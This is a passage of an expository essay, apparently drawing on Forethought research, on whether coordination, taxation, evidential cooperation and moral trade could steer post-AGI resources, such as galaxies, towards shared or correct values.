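If everyone agrees to match everyone else, each dollar a person puts towards the shared good leads to $10 billion of spending, which is worth 0.05 to them. That is twice the value per dollar of self-sims, so nobody buys self-sims. Basics are worth more than 0.05 per dollar only for the first $100, so each person spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good. The dictator has nobody to make a deal with and behaves much like an uncoordinated citizen with more money.

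The benefit to each person is smaller than the change in spending, with satisfaction rising from 260 to 505. The result also depends on a sharp threshold. With 4 billion people instead of 10 billion, a matched dollar would be worth only 0.02, and the shared good would get nothing. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people will value their own projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be a few billion. At a ratio of a few billion, nearly everyone alive today might have to join the deal.

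If people do coordinate, how altruistic they are may matter less. In the million-owner example, someone who values the shared good at 0.002 and someone who values it at 0.2 would both agree to devote their whole galaxy to it.

### Getting everyone to pay

The deal gives every owner a reason to cheat. If the other 999,999 owners create flourishing people, an owner who goes back to self-sims gets 1 + 999.999 = 1,000.999 instead of 1,000. If they all do this, they lose what they gained from the deal. Moral public goods are especially vulnerable to this free-riding because nobody can exclude those who don't contribute. A harbour can charge ships for using its lighthouse, but an owner who is glad that distant people are happy will be glad whether or not they contributed.

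Forethought's researchers at first hoped that voluntary contracts could solve the problem, especially once advanced AI made it easy to negotiate deals and enforce promises. Under an assurance contract, people contribute only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, nobody can free-ride, but a single refusal voids it. Even if each of a million owners were independently 99.999% likely to sign, the chance that all of them would sign would be less than one in 20,000.

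A lower threshold makes the contract less fragile but lets people free-ride again. Forethought models a contract for 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as their own projects. If at least 900 sign, each signatory pays $1 and everyone gets benefits worth $9 to them. Signing and not signing are equally attractive when each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract then succeeds only a third of the time. Some larger groups do worse. With 100 million people who value the shared good a hundred-thousandth as much as their own projects, each signatory would pay $1 for benefits worth $900, but the contract would succeed only about once in 100,000 attempts. If they valued the shared good a thousandth as much as their own projects, the contract would succeed 99% of the time.

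Other voluntary schemes have similar weaknesses. An organiser could pay signatories a small sum if the contract failed, but people could still hope that it would succeed without their signature. Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching their gifts, but somebody outside the scheme has to supply the matching money. Forethought also cites a 2010 proof by the economists Saijo and Yamato that some classes of one-round voluntary schemes can't guarantee that everyone will contribute. Schemes with many rounds, in which people can see who has paid, might work better, but Forethought has spent less time on them.

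Advanced technology could create new ways to cheat. Someone who expected an offer might alter their own mind so that they no longer cared about the shared good. They would then refuse to pay, and the organiser would leave them out and fund the good with other people's money, which is what the person wanted before the change. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. An organiser could try to prevent it by promising in advance to include everyone who had ever cared about the good, but then organisers and free-riders would race to commit first.

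Social pressure might persuade people to contribute in communities of hundreds or thousands, but Forethought doubts that it would work on a larger scale and therefore considers taxation the best option for now. A government that could tax all the owners and spend the money on goods they voted for would capture most of the gains, provided power was widely spread. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano similarly rejects the libertarian claim that donations can help the poor as effectively as taxes, because taxes work partly by being compulsory. Some people would have to pay for things they don't value, and Christiano accepts that the most selfish would lose a little.

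One reader doubted that people value these goods as the theory assumes. The reader argued that if governments saw the end of extreme poverty as a public good, they would coordinate on foreign aid as they do on pollution and arms control. The reader suggested that people might instead give mainly to see themselves as good, but later acknowledged the World Bank and the international target of giving 0.7% of national income. These show some coordination, though much less than we would expect if most people cared as much as the nobles do.

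### What people would have to want

The effect of coordination also depends on how people's preferences respond to prices. Many people seem to give a fairly fixed share of their income to charity, and they rarely give much more when they learn that charities are far more effective than they had thought. Forethought suggests this could happen if one part of a person cares only about private aims, another part cares only about shared ones, and the two bargain. The person may then split their resources in fixed proportions, in which case making the shared good a million times cheaper would not change how much they spent on it.

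The table uses Forethought's formulas to compare three kinds of preferences. In the second row, x units spent on private aims are worth √x, and g units that anyone spends on the shared good are worth 0.1√g.

| What each person wants | Share a dictator spends on the shared good | A million people, without coordination | A million people, with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in both, with private aims worth 1,000 times as much | 0% | 0% | 100% |
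| Diminishing returns to both | 1% | 0.000001% | 99.99% |
| A fixed tenth for the shared good | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In these cases, coordination never reduces spending on the shared good, but spreading power among people who don't coordinate can. If private spending has diminishing returns, a dictator soon satisfies their strongest private wishes and has plenty left over, whereas a million people each have their own wishes to satisfy. Suppose everyone wants one galaxy for themselves and would put any others towards the shared good. A dictator with all 20 billion reachable galaxies would devote all but one to it, while 10 billion uncoordinated people with two galaxies each would devote 10 billion in total.

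Forethought considers linear preferences plausible because they are most likely to dominate spending once owners are very wealthy. But fixed shares fit today's behaviour better, and if they persisted, all the owners together would do no more for the shared good than they would separately.

### Smaller groups and worthless goods

People who can coordinate may not choose the good with the widest appeal. Suppose a nationalist values simulations of themselves at 1 per unit of resources, benefits to the nation at 0.01, and a good that all humanity shares at 0.0001. For each unit the nationalist contributes, a deal with a billion fellow nationalists yields 10 million in value by the nationalist's lights, while a deal with all 10 billion people yields only 1 million, so the nationalist will choose the national deal.

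Even people who care a lot about the whole world may spend too little on other countries if each country acts alone. Christiano imagines that everyone in the developed countries cares equally about themselves, their country and the world. Each country might then spend 10% of its redistribution budget abroad, even though all of them would prefer an agreement to spend 50%. A treaty could fix this, but it wouldn't change the nationalist's views.

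The biggest uncertainty is what the shared good would be worth by the correct values, since deals that differ greatly in this respect could be equally successful by the owners' own standards. Suppose the owners would otherwise run self-sims with a value-efficiency of 0.001. If they switch to flourishing lives with a value-efficiency of 0.5, their galaxies become 500 times as valuable. If they all prefer to leave their galaxies as nature preserves, and those are worth zero, the deal eliminates the small value the self-sims would have had. If they share a desire to punish wrongdoers excessively, and acting on it has a value-efficiency of -0.1, their galaxies do 100 times as much harm as the self-sims would have done good.

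Forethought doesn't expect bad deals to be the norm, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. That is a reason to expect few galaxies full of punishment, but not a reason to expect popular goods to be valuable. If there are objective moral truths, many people might care at least slightly about the best use of resources, and so might naturally agree on it. But humans may especially like societies of happy humans and agree on those instead, even if other kinds of minds could have far more joy or freedom with the same resources.

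### Cooperating with agents who reason alike

Oesterheld proposes a form of cooperation that needs no contracts, taxes or contact. The proposal starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate must each choose to cooperate, which gives each of the other 19 $2, or to defect, which gives the defector $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting than by cooperating. But everyone gets $38 if they all cooperate and only $5 if they all defect.

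Now suppose the players know they think about such problems in very similar ways. A player who decides to cooperate has evidence that the others will too, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff. Hofstadter called this superrationality. If the universe is large enough, it should contain many distant agents who reason about such choices as we do but want different things. Oesterheld argues that using some of our resources for their values gives us evidence that they use some of theirs for ours. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* uses the later name for this idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds.

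Someone who wants only to reduce suffering might live where little suffering is left. They could use their resources to prevent slightly more, or to build a happy society full of art and science, which other agents would value a hundred times as much. Somewhere else, a lover of art might have all the art they could want and be able to relieve suffering with few resources. If the two think alike and each chooses to help the other's values, both get more of what they want.

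A weak link between any two agents can be enough when there are many agents. If our cooperation raises the chance that each of a billion agents cooperates by one percentage point, we can expect 10 million more of them to do so. But with only two agents, a weaker link makes cooperation harder to justify. If each matches the other's choice 80% of the time, cooperating raises the chance that the other cooperates from 20% to 80%. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if the help each could give is worth more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times what each could gain by defecting.

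According to Forethought, the proposal is especially suited to consensus goods. If I spend a dollar on copies of myself, I learn that similar agents are probably spending theirs on copies of themselves, which I don't care about. If I spend it on something we all value, I learn that they are probably doing the same. Free-riding is a bad strategy because deciding to free-ride is evidence that the others are free-riding too. Even a dictator with no rivals on Earth would have partners elsewhere. An agent's gain depends on the ratio of correlated agents who share its consensus values to those who share its private ones, and Forethought's researchers disagree about how large that ratio is.

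All this assumes that we should act on what our choices reveal about other agents, even when we can't affect them. Causal decision theorists reject this, since a distant stranger will do the same thing whatever we choose. They can point to cases where following such evidence looks foolish. Suppose a gene makes people chew gum and also develop throat abscesses, which gum helps prevent. Chewing gum is then evidence of having the gene, but avoiding gum doesn't remove the gene and only gives up the protection. Oesterheld replies that in the gum case a gene influences both the choice and the disease, whereas the agents' choices match because they result from similar reasoning. Several decision theories treat the two cases differently for this reason.

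Agents who reason like us must also have different values. If only near-copies of us make the same choices, they will mostly want what we want already, and there will be little to trade. Oesterheld thinks that how well an agent pursues its goals has little to do with what those goals are, so the same style of reasoning should occur alongside many different values. Oesterheld also lists five conditions that a partner must meet:

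- It cares about the state of the world, and not only about its own actions or state of mind.
- It cares about what happens in the regions where its partners live.
- Its partners can work out roughly what it values.
- Its partners are able to provide some of what it values.
- Helping each other produces more for both sides than if each pursued only its own aims.

Many agents would fail at least one of these. An alien species that cared only about its own members, for example, could gain nothing from us if its bodies couldn't exist under our laws of physics. We also have only indirect evidence about what distant civilisations want, such as how evolution tends to shape moral attitudes. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this research, the organisation does not currently prioritise the topic.

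A deal that included aliens might produce better consensus goods than one among humans, because a good that appeals to very different minds is less likely to reflect a purely human taste. But the civilisations might agree mainly on things that help with almost any goal, such as survival, growth and knowledge. If those have little value in themselves, even perfect cooperation among a vast number of agents could produce little of value.

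## How much can compromise recover for holders of correct values?

Hybrid and consensus goods work because agents share some of what they want, but agents can also make deals because they differ, with each giving up something it cares little about. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes exchanges that people's moral differences make possible. In the purest cases, each party thinks the exchange makes the world better.

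In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to the world's poor but thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he gives up meat. Neither would have made this change without the deal, and each thinks the result is well worth a small sacrifice. Victoria could also pay strangers to become vegetarians, and they might do it only for the money.

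A minority with the correct values could buy resources that others value less, pay others to use theirs differently, or agree to divide space so that each group gets the places it cares about most.

### Dividing space by preference

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a hypothetical society in which most people think common-sense utopia achieves nearly all possible value, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. If the majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and the utilitarians take every other galaxy, both groups get almost everything they want, with the utilitarians giving up only one galaxy in 20 billion.

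*Stratified Utopia* extends this idea to a series of shells around Earth. The innermost shell is a world like ours without factory farming or extreme poverty. Farther out, people live for centuries or inhabit virtual worlds, and the most distant galaxies contain whatever best satisfies values that few people today would recognise. The essay calls values "mundane" if human-scale quantities of resources satisfy them and they focus on the near future, and "exotic" if more resources always satisfy them better and they give all times equal weight. People with exotic values can therefore wait billions of years for distant galaxies, which are of little use to people with mundane values.

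The essay illustrates the gains from compromise with a simple model. Under mundane values, nearby resources matter 100 times as much as distant ones, and under exotic values the reverse is true. If each side gets half of the nearby resources and half of the distant ones, each achieves half of its maximum. If one side takes everything nearby and the other takes everything distant, each achieves 99%.

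In this model, even a small minority can do very well. Suppose the exotic side starts with 1% of nearby resources and 1% of distant ones. It could offer its nearby 1% in return for all the distant resources, and the majority would come out very slightly ahead. The minority would go from 1% of its maximum to 99%. But the majority could hold out for much better terms, because the minority would gain from trading its nearby resources for anything more than 0.01% of the distant ones. Nash bargaining, a standard solution that picks the deal maximising the product of the two sides' gains, gives the minority 51% of the distant resources, which is just enough for a mostly-great future by its standards.

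That result assumes that the majority respects the minority's property. Tomasik argues that compromises inevitably reflect power, and that each side can expect roughly what it would win on average by fighting. A minority with no chance of winning a fight may get no deal at all if nothing else restrains the majority.

*Stratified Utopia* gives its own proposal only about a 5% chance. It assigns a 75% chance that resources will go to whoever values them most, 50% that people with mundane values and people with exotic values will have comparable influence, 45% that the two groups will still want different resources when the division takes place, and 30% that the division will last. The second condition may be stricter than necessary, since a 1% minority can gain so much. The third seems harder to do without. People who told an AI system to make them as much money as possible could end up competing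 for galaxies they didn't want to use, and people who care about status may want galaxies because their neighbours have them. Attachments to particular places are more promising, because someone who wants to protect Jerusalem or the Ganges can't accept a distant planet as a substitute.

Groups can also divide resources by amount, regardless of location. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses digital "super-beneficiaries", which would get far more wellbeing from each unit of resources than humans can. Suppose these beings receive 99.99% of all resources and humans receive 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, that is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. For ordinary humans, it may be at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because their share would still make them astronomically rich (two million galaxies if the total were 20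 billion).

Keeping such an agreement once one side is much stronger is the harder problem. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold humans' rights. That might work, but it may not be acceptable to design minds to consent to an arrangement that favours their designers.

### Buying galaxies

If a small amount of resources almost fully satisfies the correct values, and nobody else does any harm, compromise can recover nearly all the value. Holders of the correct values may not even have to trade for those resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend giving a small fraction of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, because we are uncertain which view is correct and other views would lose almost nothing.

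If the correct values are linear and everyone else's uses are worthless, the value of the future equals the share of resources that holders of correct values end up with. They must find owners who will give up their resources for little in return. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. The collector could acquire most of them while owning only a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money.

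Distant galaxies could be similarly cheap to buy from impatient owners. Someone who discounts future benefits by 1% a year values a galaxy they can't use for 10,000 years at less than 10^-43 of one they could use today. A patient buyer could get the distant galaxy by offering that person a slightly more comfortable life now. Differences in attitudes to risk could also create bargains, since some owners would prefer something certain to a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

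But other people with linear preferences will also be buying galaxies. Someone who wants endless copies of themselves has as much use for cheap galaxies as a total utilitarian does. Suppose everyone without linear preferences sells almost all their galaxies for small payments, and those with linear preferences buy them in proportion to what they already own. The table shows how a minority that starts with 1% of resources would do.

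| Share of resources that all people with linear preferences hold before trade | Share the minority holds after trade |
|---|---|
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

The second row matches MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess that altruists are ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If the guess is right, holders of correct values would need about 5% of resources at the start to reach a mostly-great future by buying galaxies. But the guess covers all altruists, including those with incorrect values. If altruists start with 1% of resources and only a tenth of them hold the correct values, buying galaxies raises the correct values' share from 0.1% to 1%. The tenfold multiple would shrink if more people came to have linear preferences, which would move us to a lower row of the table.

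Some owners may refuse to sell at any price. Tomasik notes that when people regard something as sacred, offering them money seems to make them less willing to compromise. They are more willing to give up one sacred value for another, so a buyer might do better to offer protection for a holy site than a large payment.

There may also be no market in galaxies. *On Owning Galaxies* criticises the assumption that property rights will survive extremely advanced AI, so that shares in today's companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. Even if these rights survive, the trades could seem unfair. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to a scenario in which some people buy up others' galaxies and the distribution of wealth before advanced AI becomes permanent. Someone who sells a galaxy cheaply because they can't yet imagine wanting it may have a legitimate complaint later.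 Unfair trades also matter for the value of the future, because people may try to reverse sales they come to resent.

Despite these doubts, the prospect of convergence and trade made MacAskill more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future*, he had estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought, he raised this to nearly 10% after encountering some of these arguments, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after studying them in more depth.

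Trade can only help the correct values if someone who holds them has something to trade. Suppose one person in a thousand would reach the correct values after reflection. If ten people chosen at random controlled all the resources, there would be a 99% chance that none of them held those values. If 10,000 people chosen at random controlled the resources, at least one would almost certainly hold them. The expected share of resources held by people with the correct values is a thousandth in both cases, but only with 10,000 owners is there likely to be someone who could increase that share through trade.

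Other people's trades might still help if nobody with the correct values takes part. Ord thinks our moral views probably cluster near the truth, so trades that improve the world according to many of those views will usually improve it according to the correct one. This is more reassuring about donations and diets, where most moral views largely agree, than about how to fill a galaxy, because views that agree about ordinary cases may have very different ideals.

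### Paying others to stop causing harm

When other owners' uses are harmful, holders of correct values may do more good by changing those uses than by adding to their own resources. Tomasik imagines a company that trains robots with a very effective algorithm that also makes them suffer. Campaigners want the algorithm banned, and after a long dispute both sides agree that the company may use it only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. Most of the suffering ends, and the company can still use the algorithm for the work that matters most to it.

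An example with invented figures shows how large the gains could be. Suppose holders of correct values control 1% of resources, and everyone else's uses have an average value-efficiency of -0.1. Without trade, the future is worth -0.089. Now suppose the other owners would stop causing harm in return for extra resources equal to 0.05% of what they already own, perhaps because workers that feel no pain are slightly slower. Compensating them all would take about 5% of the minority's resources. If the other owners' uses then have zero value, the future is worth about 0.0095.

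Each unit of resources the minority spends on this deal does 200 times as much good as the best use it could make of that unit itself. But the result depends on how much the minority must give up to stop the harm. The table assumes that if the minority doesn't have enough resources to stop all of the harm, it can make a deal to stop part of it.

| Payment owners require, as a share of their resources | Share of the minority's budget needed to stop all harm | Value of the future after the best deal |
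|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 0.0095 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 0.005 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.0001 |
| 5% | 495% | -0.079 |
| 20% | 1,980% | -0.089 |

At an exchange rate of 5%, the minority does best to trade away all its resources, which prevents about a fifth of the harm. At 20%, the trade isn't worth making, because each unit of resources would prevent only half a unit of harm.

The minority does much better if the harm is concentrated. If a tenth of the other owners cause all of it, the minority has to pay only them. Even at a price of 5%, this takes half the minority's budget and makes the future worth about 0.005 instead of -0.079. Cruelty could still be expensive to stop, because an owner who enjoys it would be giving up what they want most, while an owner who causes suffering by accident would lose only some convenience.

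A buyer who wants to pay only for changed behavior needs what Ord calls counterfactual trust, meaning confidence that the other party wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. Paul might have become a vegetarian anyway, and even he may not know. Contracts and inspections can show what an owner did, but not whether the payment changed it. If four in five owners wouldn't have caused harm and the buyer can't tell which, paying all of them makes each prevented harm cost five times as much.

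Payments can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop. A person who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay them to give it up. Ord expects this to erode the gains from trade without making things worse overall, because people would stop making offers they believed were counterproductive. That seems right if the people paying can see the effects. Someone paying the owners of distant galaxies might not learn for millions of years that the offers had backfired. Owners might also threaten to create suffering unless others pay them, and if they carried out even a few such threats, the harm could outweigh all the gains from trade.

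A deal must also specify what counts as harm. A supplement on space governance to the scenario *AI 2040* acknowledges that working out exactly what counts as torture or slavery might take considerable reflection, even for advanced AI. If a contract forbids pain but owners can create an equally bad state that its definition of pain doesn't cover, they may comply while leaving much of the harm in place.

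Small failures matter little on a linear view that weighs goods and bads equally. In the deal that requires the smallest concession, if 1% of the harm remained, the value of the future would fall only from 0.0095 to 0.0085. Small failures matter much more on other views. If the same deal left only a millionth of the harm, then with 20 billion galaxies, the remaining harm would be equivalent to about 2,000 galaxies used as badly as the best use is good. If we aggregate goods and bads separately, with a low upper limit on goods and no limit on bads, that is easily enough to make the future terrible. If no amount of bliss can compensate for a tortured life, a single failure is enough to make it terrible.

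MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that if society can prevent value-destroying threats, compromise will lead to a mostly-great future on all views except linear ones. This seems too optimistic about views that aggregate goods and bads separately. On these views, suffering caused by accident counts as much as suffering caused to carry out a threat, so preventing threats wouldn't be enough. People who hold these views should probably spend nearly all their resources on reducing harm, because they could get close to the ceiling on goods with a very small share of them.

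### Utopias that the other side hates

Dividing the universe works badly if each side thinks the other's utopia is worse than nothing. Someone who sees wild nature as full of suffering might want to replace it with a carefully managed world, while someone else might see life in that world as a kind of torture. If each of them gets half the galaxies, both will find half the universe dreadful.

Suppose two groups each control half of all resources. Each values a universe used entirely its own way at 1 and one used entirely the other's way at -0.8. Dividing the universe is then worth only 0.5 - 0.4, or 0.1, to each. If both value some third use of the whole universe at 0.3, they would do better to choose that use. So hatred of each other's ideals can make groups more willing to compromise, because each gains when the other gives up its plans. If they valued each other's use at -1.5 and couldn't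 agree on a third use, both would rather leave every galaxy empty than divide them.

Ord describes a similar deal between two colleagues who plan to give $1,000 each to opposing campaigns on gun control. The donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. In 2012, a website called Repledge tried to arrange such deals between supporters of the two main American parties, but it closed before any took place, presumably because of legal questions about political donations.

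These deals depend on the two sides having similar power. If one group in the galaxy example controls 99% of resources, it achieves 0.982 without a deal and has no reason to accept a third use worth 0.3. The other group gets -0.782. To do better, it would have to find some feature of the majority's galaxies that it hated and the majority didn't much care about, and trade some of its resources to have that changed.

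Some of these conflicts may be less severe than they look. People who are most troubled by suffering in nature usually care about its total amount, so they should care much more about billions of distant galaxies than about Earth. They could leave Earth's wildernesses alone if nature lovers agreed not to spread wild animals to other planets. This kind of deal isn't possible when both sides care about the same small place, as when two religions each want a temple on the same hill.

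A majority can also prevent trade by law. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that under majority rule, people could ban activities that they don't especially value but that a minority values highly. Suppose the majority bans the best use of resources, and the best remaining use has a value-efficiency of 0.001. Holders of correct values with a 1% share would then achieve 0.00001 instead of 0.01, and acquiring more galaxies would hardly help. But a majority could also ban causing suffering, so that the minority wouldn't have to give up resources to prevent it. In the harm example, this ban would raise the value of the future from -0.089 to 0.01.

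### When to make a deal

The easiest time to divide up the universe may be before anyone leaves Earth. Tomasik considers a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light years across. Delegates from the most distant galaxies, travelling as radio signals, would take 55 million years to reach the centre, and their decisions would take just as long to get back. Even then, nobody could easily check whether the inhabitants of a distant galaxy were keeping their promises.

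Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses the same problem for individual trades. If one owner agrees to run hedonium for another in a distant galaxy, either can cheat for a very long time before the other finds out, and warning other potential partners may take even longer. One remedy is to make every probe carry a system that enforces the rules wherever it settles. Tomasik suggests another: all the factions could agree on a single compromise design and send it everywhere, so that nobody could cheat by claiming more territory than they were due. Both remedies require machines that keep the same goals for billions of years while learning and changing, which Tomasik thinks would be very difficult.

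Some deals are possible only while the parties don't know the outcome. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of the United States and China competing to develop advanced AI. Each has an even chance of getting 10,000 units of resources or one. If each values resources logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase matters equally, the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to share would give them 5,000 each. Once one side knew it would win, it would have no selfish reason to agree.

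People with linear values could profit from the same uncertainty by selling insurance. Suppose one of them guarantees the owner of such a gamble 200 units whatever happens, which the owner prefers to taking the risk. The insurer receives 9,800 units half the time and pays out 199 the other half, for an average gain of about 4,800. The insurer needs enough resources to cover the losses and a way to collect the gains. Collecting could be harder, because courts often don't enforce contracts over future income.

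MacAskill and Moorhouse give another reason to bargain early. People who aren't yet rich might accept a deal that provides the comforts they most want and leaves distant galaxies to others. Once they have those comforts, the value they place on whatever they want next may rise linearly with resources, which would make them much harder to satisfy. But a small movement that expects to grow may get better terms by waiting. Tomasik compares it to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

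The main objection to early deals is that people would be making permanent choices before they had thought much about what they wanted. Those who would later come to hold correct values might not know this yet, and could sell resources they would later need. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) proposes limits on the share of future resources that anyone can stake, tests of whether people understand what they are agreeing to, and ways to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived. In the discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested going further by agreeing now only on general principles of exchange and trusting wiser successors to apply them fairly. That would reduce the risk of a foolish bargain, but whichever side turned out stronger would have more room to interpret the principles in its own favour.

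Another commenter, OscarD, would rather have the two powers build a single AI system that gives weight to both sides' values than divide the universe into two camps. An agent uncertain between two moral views can trade them off internally, without war or threats. A joint system would make hybrids and divisions of space easier to arrange, but if its designers left out the correct values, there might be no independent group left to pursue them.

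### Trading with other universes

If every agent within reach has linear values, and a galaxy serves all their aims equally well, none of them has much to offer the others in trade. They might still gain from trading with agents in other universes. If other universes exist, some may have very different laws of physics and be far better than ours at producing particular things.

Suppose people who want only bliss control our universe, which could produce either one unit of bliss or ten units of crystals. In another universe, agents who want only crystals could produce either one unit of crystals or ten of bliss. Each side gets one unit if both produce what they want themselves, but ten if both produce what the other wants. Neither side has to value the other's goods or find a hybrid good that satisfies both, and the gain is just as large for linear values as for any others.

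Nobody could carry goods or messages between the universes, so each side would value events in the other universe that it could not observe. To cooperate, agents would have to treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents choose, as Oesterheld proposes, or simulate other universes to learn what their inhabitants want and whether they would cooperate in return. With a vast number of participants, the result might look more like everyone adopting one compromise between all their values than like a market, with each participant promoting that compromise in whatever way their own universe is best suited to.

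If this worked, our galaxies might end up full of things nobody here wanted. The future would then score close to zero on a scale that counts only what happens in our universe, even though holders of correct values had achieved far more than they could have by using every galaxy themselves.

The gain might also be smaller than in the example. If agents elsewhere badly wanted one small object in our universe, many groups here could offer to make it, and competition would push what they got in return down towards the value of the resources needed to make it. We also don't know what our universe is comparatively good at producing, or whether there are other universes at all. People who reject evidential reasoning will see no benefit in filling our galaxies with crystals.
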